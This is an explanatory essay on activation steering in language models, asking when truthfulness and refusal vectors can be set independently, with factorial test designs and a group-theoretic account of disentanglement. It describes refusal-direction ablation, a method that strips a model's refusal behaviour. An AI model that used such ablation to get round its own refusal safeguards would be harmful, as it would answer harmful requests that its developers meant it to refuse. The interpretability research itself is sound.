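# When Two Safety-Relevant Concepts Can Be Steered Independently in Language Models

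## Steering vectors and the ways two of them can interfere

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by altering the numbers the model computes internally between reading a prompt and producing an answer. It changes neither the model's weights, as further training does, nor its input, as prompting does, and its effect ends when the developer switches it off. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, to make them refuse more or fewer requests, and to control the tone, length or language of their replies.

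Steering one property at a time is well established, but Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that real deployments must satisfy several at once. The central question is therefore when a developer can set each of two steering interventions without disturbing the other. Research on how neural networks represent their inputs offers a candidate answer in a mathematical definition of disentanglement, under which each of several groups of transformations changes only its own part of a representation. It is still unclear whether that definition gives a test that someone could run on a language model. Part of the difficulty is that "independent" can refer to the geometry of the interventions' directions, the statistics of the data, the behaviour the interventions produce or the algebra of applying them, and two interventions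 can be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

### How a steering vector works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, 4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. This list is the activation, and it is convenient to treat it as a vector, a point or arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A layer does not overwrite the activation. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

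next activation = activation + attention output + feed-forward output

In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token by itself. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token. Since all later layers read from the same total, a change at a middle layer can affect all of them and the model's output.

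To make a steering vector, researchers usually compare two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of a range of chat models, averaged the activations of each set, and subtracted:

refusal vector = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

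They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts. The same method gives a truthfulness vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, attached true answers to some copies and false answers to others, and subtracted the mean of the false set from the mean of the true set. Averaging cancels random variation within each set but not other systematic differences between the sets, so a vector can carry more than the intended concept.

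*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common variants: Activation Addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, Inference-Time Intervention works on individual attention heads, and Representation Engineering uses the main axis of variation among the differences between pairs. One could also train a classifier to detect the concept and steer along the direction it finds, but the best direction for detection may not be the best one for steering. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best detecting direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as the difference of means did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

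The simplest way to apply a vector v is to add it to the activation x at a chosen layer:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The alternative is directional ablation, which removes the component of the activation along one direction. If r is the refusal vector scaled to length one, ablation computes

x′ = x − (r·x)r

where r·x is the length of x along r. In two dimensions, with r = (1, 0) and x = (3, 2), adding 4r gives (7, 2) and ablating r gives (0, 2). Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whatever it was before. Ablation sends the component to zero whatever it was before, and has no strength to adjust. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but ablated at every layer, so that the model could not write the direction back in further up the stack.

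Steering strengths do not carry over between models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) applies vectors of length one at α = 100 in a Gemma model and α = 2.5 in a Llama model, because activations in some models are far longer than in others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

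### Why a developer would want two separate controls

Truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests are a natural pair to study. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) defines truthfulness as giving factually correct answers from the knowledge available to the model while suppressing as little harmless information as possible. It defines refusal as the mechanisms that block or restrict responses to harmful or sensitive prompts. The two can conflict when a prompt contains alarming words but has an innocent purpose. If a nurse asks how a particular poison acts, a model that refuses withholds a correct answer the nurse needs, even though it says nothing false.

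Products differ in how truthful they need to be and how often they should refuse. A poisons information service for hospitals needs high truthfulness and few refusals, while a chatbot for the general public needs high truthfulness and firm refusals. A tool for writing fiction may be less truthful but still refuse to explain how to build a weapon. Steering can substantially improve honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent. MASK checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A developer who adopts such a vector also needs to know how it affects refusals.

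### Four ways to fail

Testing whether two vectors interfere takes four runs of the same model on the same prompts: with neither vector, with only the truthfulness vector (A), with only the refusal vector (B), and with both. Medical researchers use this two-by-two design to test two treatments in a single trial. Each run produces a truthfulness readout T, for example the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, and a refusal readout R, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Joad and colleagues also record over-refusal, the share of benign requests that the model refuses. Over-refusal matters because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on R.

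A cross-effect is the change in one behaviour when the developer steers only the other:

cross-effect of A on refusal = R(A) − R(neither)

cross-effect of B on truthfulness = T(B) − T(neither)

The influence of truthfulness on refusal can differ from the influence of refusal on truthfulness. Raj uses the same subtraction and writes it as a function of layer and strength, since a cross-effect found at one setting may grow or vanish at another.

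An interaction is the part of the joint result that the separate effects do not predict. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the standard formula for a difference in rates, which for refusal reads:

interaction = R(both) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

The interaction can be regrouped as [R(both) − R(B)] − [R(A) − R(neither)], which is the effect of the truthfulness vector when the refusal vector is on, minus its effect when the refusal vector is off. An interaction is harder to measure than a cross-effect because it combines four noisy measurements instead of two. With 200 independent prompts in each run and rates near one half, the standard error is about 0.07 for the interaction and 0.05 for the cross-effect.

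Cross-effects and interactions can occur without each other, as these invented refusal rates show:

| | Cross-effect, no interaction | Interaction, no cross-effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness vector only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Refusal vector only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both vectors | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cross-effect of A on refusal | −0.20 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.20 |

In the left column, the truthfulness vector lowers refusal by 20 points whether or not the refusal vector is on. This side effect is serious but predictable, and the developer can restore the lost refusals by steering refusal upwards. The problem in the right column is easier to miss. A developer who tested the truthfulness vector by itself would see no change in refusals and conclude that it is safe, but it cancels the entire benefit of the refusal vector when both are on.

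The order effect compares the two sequences in which a developer can apply the interventions:

order effect = R(A then B) − R(B then A)

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) calls this property order sensitivity and treats interventions as more composable when their performance does not depend on the order. Adding two vectors at the same layer gives the same sum in either order, so the order has no effect. Order can matter when one of the interventions is an ablation. Ablating the refusal direction after adding the truthfulness vector removes any part of the truthfulness vector that lies along the refusal direction, while ablating first leaves that part in. If the vectors are applied at different layers, the sequence of layers fixes the order, so a developer who swaps the vectors also changes the layer at which each one is applied.

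The remaining failure is general damage, in which steering degrades the model's output as a whole. Sadeghi and Becker measure it on neutral sentences that have nothing to do with the concept:

K = average of KL(next-token probabilities without steering ‖ next-token probabilities with steering)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They caution that equal K on neutral text may not mean equal disruption on the task itself. Raj instead accepts a vector only if accuracy on three general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning falls by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Ablation can also disrupt a model, because it sets a component to exactly zero, a value the model may never normally produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model, Hermes Eagle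 RWKV v5, produced nonsense for this reason. A gentler version of ablation, used in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), sets the component to its average value.

General damage to the model can look like a cross-effect. A model that produces gibberish does not refuse, so its refusal rate drops even if the steering is unrelated to refusal. *Steering the Language Axis* controls for this by also steering with random vectors of the same length as the real one. If a random vector lowers refusals just as much, the drop is not evidence of a link between truthfulness and refusal. The developer should also run this check when steering with both vectors, since two vectors that the model tolerates separately may damage it when combined.

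### An interaction depends on the scale

The interaction in the left column of the table is zero only when refusal rates are measured in percentage points. Another common scale is log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at p = 0.50, rises without limit as p approaches 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0. On this scale, the four refusal rates 0.70, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.70 become 0.85, 0, 2.20 and 0.85, and the interaction becomes −0.50.

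The reverse happens just as easily. Suppose that a behaviour has probability 0.50 and that each of two vectors alone adds 1 to its log-odds, raising the probability to 0.73. If both together add 2, the probability is 0.88. The interaction in log-odds is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so their effects add exactly. In probability it is 0.88 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.50, or about −0.08, so the vectors seem to interfere with each other. If the starting probability is 0.05 instead, it rises to 0.13 with either vector and 0.28 with both. The interaction in probability is then about +0.08, and the same vectors seem to reinforce each other.

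Walter and Belo note that, in clinical trials, if two treatments both have some effect and do not interact on one scale, they will interact on another. The same problem arises in research on human beliefs. People judge a statement to be truer if they have heard it before, and this effect, measured in probability, is usually largest for statements they are unsure about. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two sets of experiments and found that the effect of repetition could be constant for all statements on an underlying scale similar to log-odds. The apparent interaction between repetition and plausibility may therefore come from the conversion to probabilities.

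Some findings hold on every scale that preserves order. A cross-effect of zero stays zero and a positive one stays positive, although its size depends on the scale. For example, a fall of 1 in log-odds lowers a refusal rate of 0.50 to 0.27, but lowers a rate of 0.98 only to 0.95. The interaction in the right column of the table also holds on all these scales. The truthfulness vector has no effect by itself and a clear effect when the refusal vector is on, and rescaling cannot make those two effects equal.

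Log-odds are a good first measure for steering because, in a model that answers yes or no, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, leaving aside a normalisation step. Adding two vectors to that activation therefore shifts the log-odds by the sum of their separate shifts, and the interaction is exactly zero. Vectors added earlier pass through further layers, which are not linear, so experiments have to test whether their effects add. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards various personas and found that a single vector shifted the log-odds of a matching answer roughly in proportion to its strength, but only over a limited range, and the pattern broke down when they steered too strongly.

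Averaging over prompts can make two vectors appear to interact even when they don't interact in log-odds on any single prompt. Suppose half the prompts start at refusal log-odds of −3 and half at +3, and each vector adds exactly 1 on every prompt. The average refusal rate is then 0.50 with neither vector, 0.55 with either one alone and 0.63 with both. Converting these averages to log-odds gives an interaction of about 0.13. Where the model's probabilities are available, it is safer to compute the interaction for each prompt and then average.

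Any claim that two vectors are independent must therefore specify the scale used to measure their effects. Drug researchers face the same choice when they test whether two compounds combine additively. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for outcomes bounded between 0 and 1, and reporting results on a second scale when the right one is uncertain. For refusals, the second scale should probably be probability, because the number of harmful requests a deployed model answers depends directly on the refusal rate.

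## Disentanglement defined by groups of transformations

The sizes of cross-effects and interactions depend on the scale used to measure a model's output. The algebraic definition of independence does not need such a scale, because it describes how transformations move points in the model's representation space. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known version of this definition.

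Researchers already agreed that a disentangled representation should separate the factors behind the data, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. They disagreed about what counts as a factor and whether each factor should take up one dimension or several. Higgins and colleagues borrowed an approach from physics, which often studies the transformations an object can undergo instead of the object itself. They defined a factor as something that certain transformations change while leaving everything else the same. Other definitions remain in use, and *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) examines which properties are essential and when one definition implies another.

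### Groups, actions and equivariant maps

A group is a set of transformations with a rule for composing them. Writing gh for "first h, then g", the rule must satisfy three requirements:

- Grouping does not matter: (fg)h = f(gh).
- Some transformation e, the identity, changes nothing: eg = ge = g.
- Every transformation g has an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it: g⁻¹g = gg⁻¹ = e.

The turns of a dial with N positions form a group called the cyclic group C_N. Turning the dial N steps returns it to the start, so N − k more steps undo a turn of k steps. The rotations of a solid object about its centre form another group, called SO(3). Two transformations g and h commute if gh = hg, but some groups contain transformations that do not commute.

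A group action specifies the point g·x to which each transformation g sends each point x of a space. The identity must leave every point where it is, and (gh)·x must equal g·(h·x). One group can act on many spaces. For example, C₄ can turn a dial with four positions or rotate a plane by quarter turns.

The direct product G₁ × G₂ combines two groups into one, like two dials side by side. Its elements are pairs, and they compose part by part:

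(g₁, g₂)(h₁, h₂) = (g₁h₁, g₂h₂)

The transformation (g₁, e) turns only the first dial, and (e, g₂) turns only the second. Composing them in either order gives (g₁, g₂), so transformations from different factors of a direct product always commute, even if transformations within one factor do not.

Suppose now that a group acts on two spaces, W and Z, and that f maps W to Z. The map is equivariant if

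f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every g and every w.

For example, suppose f maps position k of the dial to the point on a circle at an angle of 360k/N degrees. Turning the dial one step and then applying f gives the same point as applying f first and then rotating that point by 360/N degrees.

### The three conditions

Higgins and colleagues start from a set W of world states. A generative process b turns each state into an observation, such as an image, and an inference process h turns the observation into a point in the representation space Z. The map f does both steps, so f(w) = h(b(w)). A group G acts on the world states and splits into a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ. The representation is disentangled with respect to that decomposition if it meets three conditions:

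1. There is an action of G on Z.
2. The map f is equivariant between the actions on W and Z.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that only Gᵢ affects Zᵢ, and every other Gⱼ leaves it fixed.

With two factors, the splitting condition reads

(g₁, g₂)·(z₁, z₂) = (g₁·z₁, g₂·z₂)

If Z is a vector space, its parts are subspaces, and every vector in Z can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each subspace.

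A representation f that sends different world states to different points meets the first two conditions, at least on the points that f reaches, because one can define g·z by finding the state that z came from, transforming that state and mapping the result back into Z. This can fail when f merges two states into one point z, for instance because one object hides behind another. If g would bring the hidden object into view in only one of the two states, g·z would have to equal two different points.

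Whether a representation that loses no information is disentangled therefore depends only on the splitting condition. This condition is restrictive because the parts must be subspaces. If any labelling of the points counted as a split, one could label each point with the factors of the world state it came from, and every representation that loses no information would pass.

The subspaces may have any number of dimensions and need not line up with the coordinate axes. Suppose a network stores two numbers p and q as the pair (p + q, p − q). Changing p changes both coordinates, but the representation is still disentangled because the pair equals p(1, 1) + q(1, −1), so changing p moves it only along (1, 1) and changing q moves it only along (1, −1).

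Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter version, the linear disentangled representation, in which each group acts on its subspace by multiplying vectors by a matrix.

### A grid world

Their running example is a single object on an N × N grid. It can move horizontally or vertically, and it can change colour in N steps around a colour wheel. An object that leaves the grid at one edge comes back at the opposite edge. The world has N³ states, and its group is G_x × G_y × G_c, where each factor is a copy of C_N.

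The simplest representation stores the horizontal position x, the vertical position y and the colour c as whole numbers from 0 to N − 1. It is disentangled, since moving right changes only x, but it is not linear. Multiplying the zero vector by a matrix always gives the zero vector, but moving right must change x from 0 to 1.

The linear version places each factor on its own circle, using complex numbers:

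f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

The number e^(iθ) is the point on the unit circle at angle θ, and multiplying by it rotates the plane by θ. The three basic transformations are therefore:

- one step right: (z_x, z_y, z_c) → (e^(2πi/N) z_x, z_y, z_c)
- one step up: (z_x, z_y, z_c) → (z_x, e^(2πi/N) z_y, z_c)
- one colour step: (z_x, z_y, z_c) → (z_x, z_y, e^(2πi/N) z_c)

On a grid with N = 4, each step multiplies one coordinate by i, which is a quarter turn. The state (1, 0, 3) has the representation (i, 1, −i). A step to the right changes this to (−1, 1, −i), which is the representation of (2, 0, 3).

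Each complex coordinate amounts to two real ones, so the same representation has six real dimensions. A step in any factor applies the rotation matrix

```
R = | cos(2π/N)  −sin(2π/N) |
    | sin(2π/N)   cos(2π/N) |
```

to that factor's pair of coordinates and leaves the other two pairs unchanged. As a 6 × 6 matrix, a step to the right has the blocks R, I, I along its diagonal, where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A step up has I, R, I, and a colour step has I, I, R.

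Higgins and colleagues also trained an existing autoencoder, CCI-VAE, on images of such a world. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Three of CCI-VAE's numbers roughly tracked the three factors, but it laid each factor out along a line instead of a circle and so lost the wrap-around.

### Rotations in three dimensions

An object that can turn in space seems to have three factors as well, one for each axis. Let x point to the right, y away from the viewer and z upwards. A quarter turn about each of the first two axes moves points as follows:

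- about the x axis: (x, y, z) → (x, −z, y)
- about the y axis: (x, y, z) → (z, y, −x)

The object's final orientation depends on the order of the two turns. The top of the object starts at (0, 0, 1). Turning about x first moves the top to (0, −1, 0), facing the viewer, and the turn about y leaves it there. Turning about y first moves it to (1, 0, 0), on the right, and the turn about x leaves it there.

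Suppose rotations about x acted only on one subspace of a representation and rotations about y only on another. By the splitting condition, applying the two rotations in either order would lead to the same point, (g₁·z₁, g₂·z₂). By equivariance, that point would have to represent both final orientations. A representation that assigns different points to these orientations therefore cannot disentangle rotation axis by axis. The rotations about the three axes generate SO(3), but SO(3) is not their direct product.

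Rotation as a whole can still be separated from colour. Painting an object and then turning it gives the same result as turning it and then painting it, so the group is the direct product SO(3) × G_c. One subspace then changes under all rotations and another under changes of colour.

*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, 2020) connects this to vector arithmetic. A common way to complete the analogy "a is to b as c is to d" is to compute d = b + c − a. Vectors can be added in any order with the same result, but if the changes from a to b and from a to c are rotations about different axes, the order matters and there are two equally good candidates for d. The analogy has a unique answer when the two changes come from different factors of a direct product.

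### Commuting is not enough

Transformations of independent factors must commute, but commuting transformations can still act on the same part of a representation. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the representation be the single number x = ab, which records whether a and b agree. Flipping the sign of either a or b flips the sign of x. The two flips commute, since doing both in either order returns x to its original value. The map from (a, b) to x is also equivariant. But the splitting condition fails because both flips change the representation's only coordinate.

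Under the linear definition, we can explain this case by breaking a representation into its smallest pieces. A linear action is irreducible if the group maps no subspace to itself except the zero subspace and the whole space. Any linear action of a finite group breaks up into irreducible pieces. If the group is a direct product G₁ × G₂ and the coordinates are complex numbers, each irreducible piece is a tensor product of an irreducible piece for G₁ and one for G₂. The tensor product of a vector v with m coordinates and a vector w with n coordinates has the mn products vᵢwⱼ as its coordinates, where G₁ acts on v and G₂ acts on w.

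A piece is trivial for a group if that group leaves it unchanged. In a linear disentangled representation, at most one of the two factors in each tensor product may be non-trivial. The two sign flips have four irreducible pieces, each with a single coordinate:

| Coordinate | Flipping a | Flipping b | Allowed in a linear disentangled representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | no change | no change | yes |
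| a | changes sign | no change | yes |
| b | no change | changes sign | yes |
| ab | changes sign | changes sign | no |

The grid world has similar mixed pieces. The coordinate e^(2πi(x+c)/N) is the product of the position and colour coordinates, and it rotates by the same angle whether the object moves right or changes colour.

One coordinate that mixes two factors is enough to keep a representation from being disentangled, even if each factor also has its own coordinate. In (a, b, ab), for example, flipping a changes the third coordinate as well as the first. Changing only the first produces a point that represents no state.

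### The decomposition comes first

Whether a representation is disentangled depends on how the group is decomposed. The representation (a, ab) is not disentangled for the decomposition into "flip a" and "flip b", because flipping a changes both coordinates. But the same group also decomposes into "flip b" and "flip both", and the representation is disentangled for that decomposition because flipping b changes only the second coordinate and flipping both a and b changes only the first.

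The grid world also has several decompositions. If all changes of position form one factor and changes of colour another, a representation that mixes horizontal and vertical position can still be disentangled, but not if the two directions are separate factors. Some groups can be split further than is useful. For example, a cycle of six positions is the direct product of a cycle of two and a cycle of three. A cycle of four cannot be split into two cycles of two, although Higgins and colleagues suggest that it may be. In a product of two cycles of two, repeating any transformation twice returns to the start, whereas a single step around a cycle of four must be repeated four times.

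Other decompositions combine position with colour. For example, replacing "move right" with "move right and change colour" as one of the factors still gives a direct product. Higgins and colleagues regard such mixtures as unnatural and assume that the structure of the world favours a natural decomposition, but their definition contains no method for finding it. They suggest that an agent might discover it by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) proves that static observations alone are not enough.

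### Measuring how close a representation comes

The definition gives a yes or no answer, and a trained network will almost never satisfy it exactly. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear version into a score. They take images x₁, …, x_N, each produced from one base image by a known transformation gₙ, and encode them with the network h. They then undo each transformation inside the representation space. If the encoder is equivariant, all the points land in the same place. The score is how far they scatter:

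D = (1/N) Σ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹ h(xₙ) − M‖²

Here ρ(g) is the matrix by which g acts on the representation, and M is the mean of the points after undoing the transformations. Suppose an encoder places four images of an object, each a quarter turn apart, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a unit circle. Undoing the rotations moves all four points to 0 degrees, so D is zero. If the encoder had placed the last image at 300 degrees, that point would end up at 30 degrees and D would be about 0.05.

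The full metric, D_LSBD, is the smallest scatter over all linear disentangled actions, with a more general measure of distance. Tonnaer and colleagues compute an upper bound on it for factors that are rotations in a plane. For each factor, they subtract from every encoding its average over that factor's transformations and find the two directions in which the remainder varies most. They then try different numbers of turns of the representation per full turn of the factor, and keep the number that gives the least scatter.

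They applied the metric to three image sets, showing a square, an arrow and an airplane. Each set had two cyclic factors with 64 values each, chosen from shifts, rotations and changes of hue. They also used ModelNet40 and COIL-100, which show many objects from all around. None of the standard autoencoders designed for disentanglement scored well on D_LSBD, even when they did well on older metrics. Methods that scored well on D_LSBD also did well on many of the older metrics. The main exceptions were two metrics designed for factors that each occupy a single dimension, which a cyclic factor cannot do without a discontinuity.

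### Learning disentangled representations

Tonnaer and colleagues also used the scatter as a penalty during training. Their method, LSBD-VAE, scored well on all five image sets. On the square, arrow and airplane sets, it needed labels for the transformations between only a few pairs of images. But the developer has to know the group and its decomposition in advance.

A network that maps every input to zero is perfectly equivariant, so penalizing failures of equivariance is not enough. *Equivariant Latent Alignment via Flow Matching under Group Symmetries* (2026) describes the usual remedy of adding a second penalty when a decoder cannot recover the transformed input from the representation.

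A network can also learn the group from experience. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, trained a network on sequences of observations and the actions that connected them. The network encodes each observation as a point on a sphere and represents each action as a product of rotations, one for every pair of dimensions. It learns the rotation angles by predicting later observations. An added penalty, the sum of the squares of all the angles in each action except the largest, pushes each action towards rotating a single plane.

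On a 10 × 10 grid with wrap-around, the penalised network learned to rotate one plane by 36 degrees for vertical moves and another plane for horizontal ones. Without the penalty, it still learned the right group, but each action mixed several dimensions. Quessard and colleagues then replaced the images with arbitrary codes, one per position, so that neighbouring positions no longer looked alike. Their method still recovered the grid, while autoencoders trained on single observations recovered none of its structure.

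Another experiment used images of a teapot that could turn by 72 degrees about any of three axes, against a background with five colours. The network learned from one sequence of 1,000 random actions, without labels identifying the rotations. It used three dimensions for all the rotations and two others for the colour changes, which is the separation of SO(3) from colour that the definition allows. In a separate test on a 5 × 5 grid, the penalty also made predictions over many steps more accurate.

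The penalty is only a proxy for the splitting condition, since it limits how many planes each action rotates but does not stop two actions from sharing a plane. In a world with two positions and three colours, for example, a change of position could rotate a plane by 180 degrees and a change of colour could rotate the same plane by 120 degrees. All six states would land at different angles and the penalty would be zero, yet the factors would share their only plane. The method would also be hard to scale, because the number of angles per action grows with the square of the number of dimensions and would be about 8.4 million for the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama 3.1 activation. When Tonnaer and colleagues tried the method on their own data, it did fairly well on the airplane, ModelNet40 and COIL-100 but poorly on the square and the arrow.

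*Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) describes a method that jointly learns how a transformation acts and which part of the representation it should act on, so nobody has to divide the representation by hand.

Pfau and colleagues tried to do without actions. Their algorithm, GEOMANCER, uses the shape of the data. A traveller who carries an arrow around a closed loop on a globe, keeping it as parallel as the surface allows, can return with it pointing in a different direction. On a surface that is a product of several others, such a loop can turn an arrow within one factor but never from one factor into another. GEOMANCER connects each data point to its neighbours, estimates how arrows turn between them, and searches for sets of directions that this turning never mixes. It works only if the distances between data points are correct and every factor is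 curved in the right way, which is true of rotations in three dimensions but not of shifts on a flat plane.

With correct distances, GEOMANCER separated artificial data into as many as five factors. Pfau and colleagues then rendered two standard 3D models, a bunny and a dragon, with varying orientation and lighting. The table gives the average angle in radians between the subspaces that the algorithm found and the true ones:

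| Input to GEOMANCER | Bunny | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| True orientation and light position | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| The same after a random linear distortion | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Embedding built from true nearest neighbours | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Raw pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Representation learned by an autoencoder | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Chance | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The algorithm needs input that correctly reflects which states are close to one another. A linear distortion alone, which preserves all the information about the states but changes the distances between them, reduced performance to chance.

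### The problem of symmetric inputs

*Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) argues that separate subspaces are the wrong goal even for simple transformations. Suppose an image has three pixels, and a shift moves each pixel one place along and the last pixel to the front. One subspace must record only the amount of shift, while another records everything else about the image. Most images have three different shifted versions, so the first subspace needs three distinct points. But an all-black image looks the same after every shift, so it can be mapped to only one point.

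Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous encoder can achieve this kind of separation for a finite group acting on the space of all images. The problem also affects images that are only nearly symmetric. Rotating an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees gives the same triangle. If one corner has a tiny mark, the rotated image is almost the same as the original, but the encoder must still send the two images to points that are far apart.

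Their experiments showed a similar pattern. Autoencoders trained on rotated images of the handwritten digit 4 learned a coordinate for rotation, but those trained on all ten digits spread rotation across many dimensions. Another network received the correct angles during training and had to represent rotation in its first two dimensions. On a set of 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced the input with a different, more typical shape.

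The proof requires the first subspace to contain only the amount of shift. The three conditions do not require this if shifts are the only group. For example, one can split a three-pixel image into its average brightness and a two-dimensional remainder that each shift rotates by 120 degrees, with the black image at the centre of rotation. But the remainder also contains information about the picture, so it does not record only the shift.

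Bouchacourt and colleagues propose a looser definition, in which each transformation has its own matrix but the matrix may act on the whole representation. In their tests, networks of this kind learned rotations, shifts, and combinations of the two, even though rotations and shifts do not commute. The looser definition is too weak to determine whether two interventions interfere, because two transformations can satisfy it while changing all the same coordinates and giving different results depending on their order.

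### Transformations that cannot be undone

Every transformation in a group has an inverse, but many real changes do not. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) proves that an agent's actions form a group action exactly when every action is possible in every state and has an inverse that works from all states, so being able to get back by some route is not enough.

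Dean and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 × 2 grid with wrap-around, where moves have only four distinct effects: no change, a horizontal move, a vertical move, or both. These effects form a group. They then add a wall between two neighbouring cells, so that an agent that walks into it stays put. The agent can still return from anywhere, but "left" no longer undoes "right" in every cell. The number of distinct effects rises from 4 to 26, and they form a monoid, a structure that has composition and an identity but not necessarily inverses. Adding an object that the agent can eat also produces a monoid, because eating is irreversible. Dean and colleagues extend equivariance and disentanglement to structures without inverses, so that each separate part of the algebra can have its own equivariance condition.

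Quantities with a largest and a smallest value cause the same difficulty. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) points out that making the largest object bigger should not turn it into the smallest, as it would under a cyclic group, and uses monoids instead. This extension matters for steering because directional ablation sets a component to zero, which erases its original value, so it has no inverse either.

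Some transformations are reversible but apply only in certain situations. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026) criticises group-based methods for assuming that a symmetry holds in the same way everywhere, when many are partial or depend on context. No single group acting on all states can describe these symmetries. The wall in the 2 × 2 grid is a small example, since horizontal moves in the row without the wall still work as before.

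## What the definition says about adding, removing and rotating directions

The three main steering operations are adding a vector to activations, ablating a direction and rotating activations within a plane. Higgins and colleagues do not discuss steering, so the algebra below is deduced directly from their three conditions unless a paper is named as its source. Addition satisfies the definition almost automatically. Ablation is not a group action, and two rotations satisfy the definition only if their planes are perpendicular.

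### Adding vectors

The shifts along a vector v, at every possible strength, form a group. Adding αv and then βv is the same as adding (α + β)v, a strength of 0 changes nothing, and −α undoes α. With two vectors u and v, the group is the direct product of two copies of the real numbers, and it acts by

(α, β)·x = x + αu + βv

The shifts commute, and the splitting condition holds whenever u and v are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Every activation then has exactly one expression of the form

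x = au + bv + w

where w lies in a fixed subspace that makes up the rest of the space. Adding αu changes a to a + α and leaves b and w alone, and adding βv changes only b. The angle between u and v does not matter.

Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart. The activation (2, 1) equals 1.25u + 1.25v. Adding 2v gives (3.2, 2.6), which equals 1.25u + 3.25v, so a, the coefficient of u, has not changed. But the dot product with u has risen from 2 to 3.2. Steering the second concept therefore has a cross-effect if a later layer measures the first concept by its dot product with u, but not if the layer computes x₁ − 0.75x₂, which equals a. A developer cannot determine from the algebra of addition which of these the model does.

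*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) changes coordinates to make correlated steering vectors, such as those for coordination and power, orthogonal. Steering along one vector then changes exactly one coordinate. But the change of coordinates doesn't affect the result of a fixed-size shift, because converting x to the new coordinates, adding α times the converted vector and converting back still gives x + αu. The new coordinates can affect the result only if the method also uses them to decide how far to move each activation.

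Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by the mathematical structure they need. Linear dependence does not change under any invertible linear change of coordinates, but orthogonality depends on the choice of an inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths. For addition, the definition of disentanglement needs only linear structure, without an inner product.

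Linear independence is a very weak test, because two vectors that a developer estimates from data in 4,096 dimensions are practically never exact multiples of each other. Even if the developer computes the refusal vector twice, from different halves of the prompts, the two results will be nearly parallel but still linearly independent, so the definition would count them as controls for two separate factors.

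Addition fails the stricter linear definition because, as Higgins and colleagues point out, a translation is not a linear map. Appending a constant 1 to each vector, a common programming technique that lets a matrix perform the shift, does not solve the problem. The definition requires two subspaces that together fill the space, each left fixed by one of the two groups. Both shifts move every vector whose last entry is not zero, so neither subspace can contain such a vector, and the two cannot fill the space.

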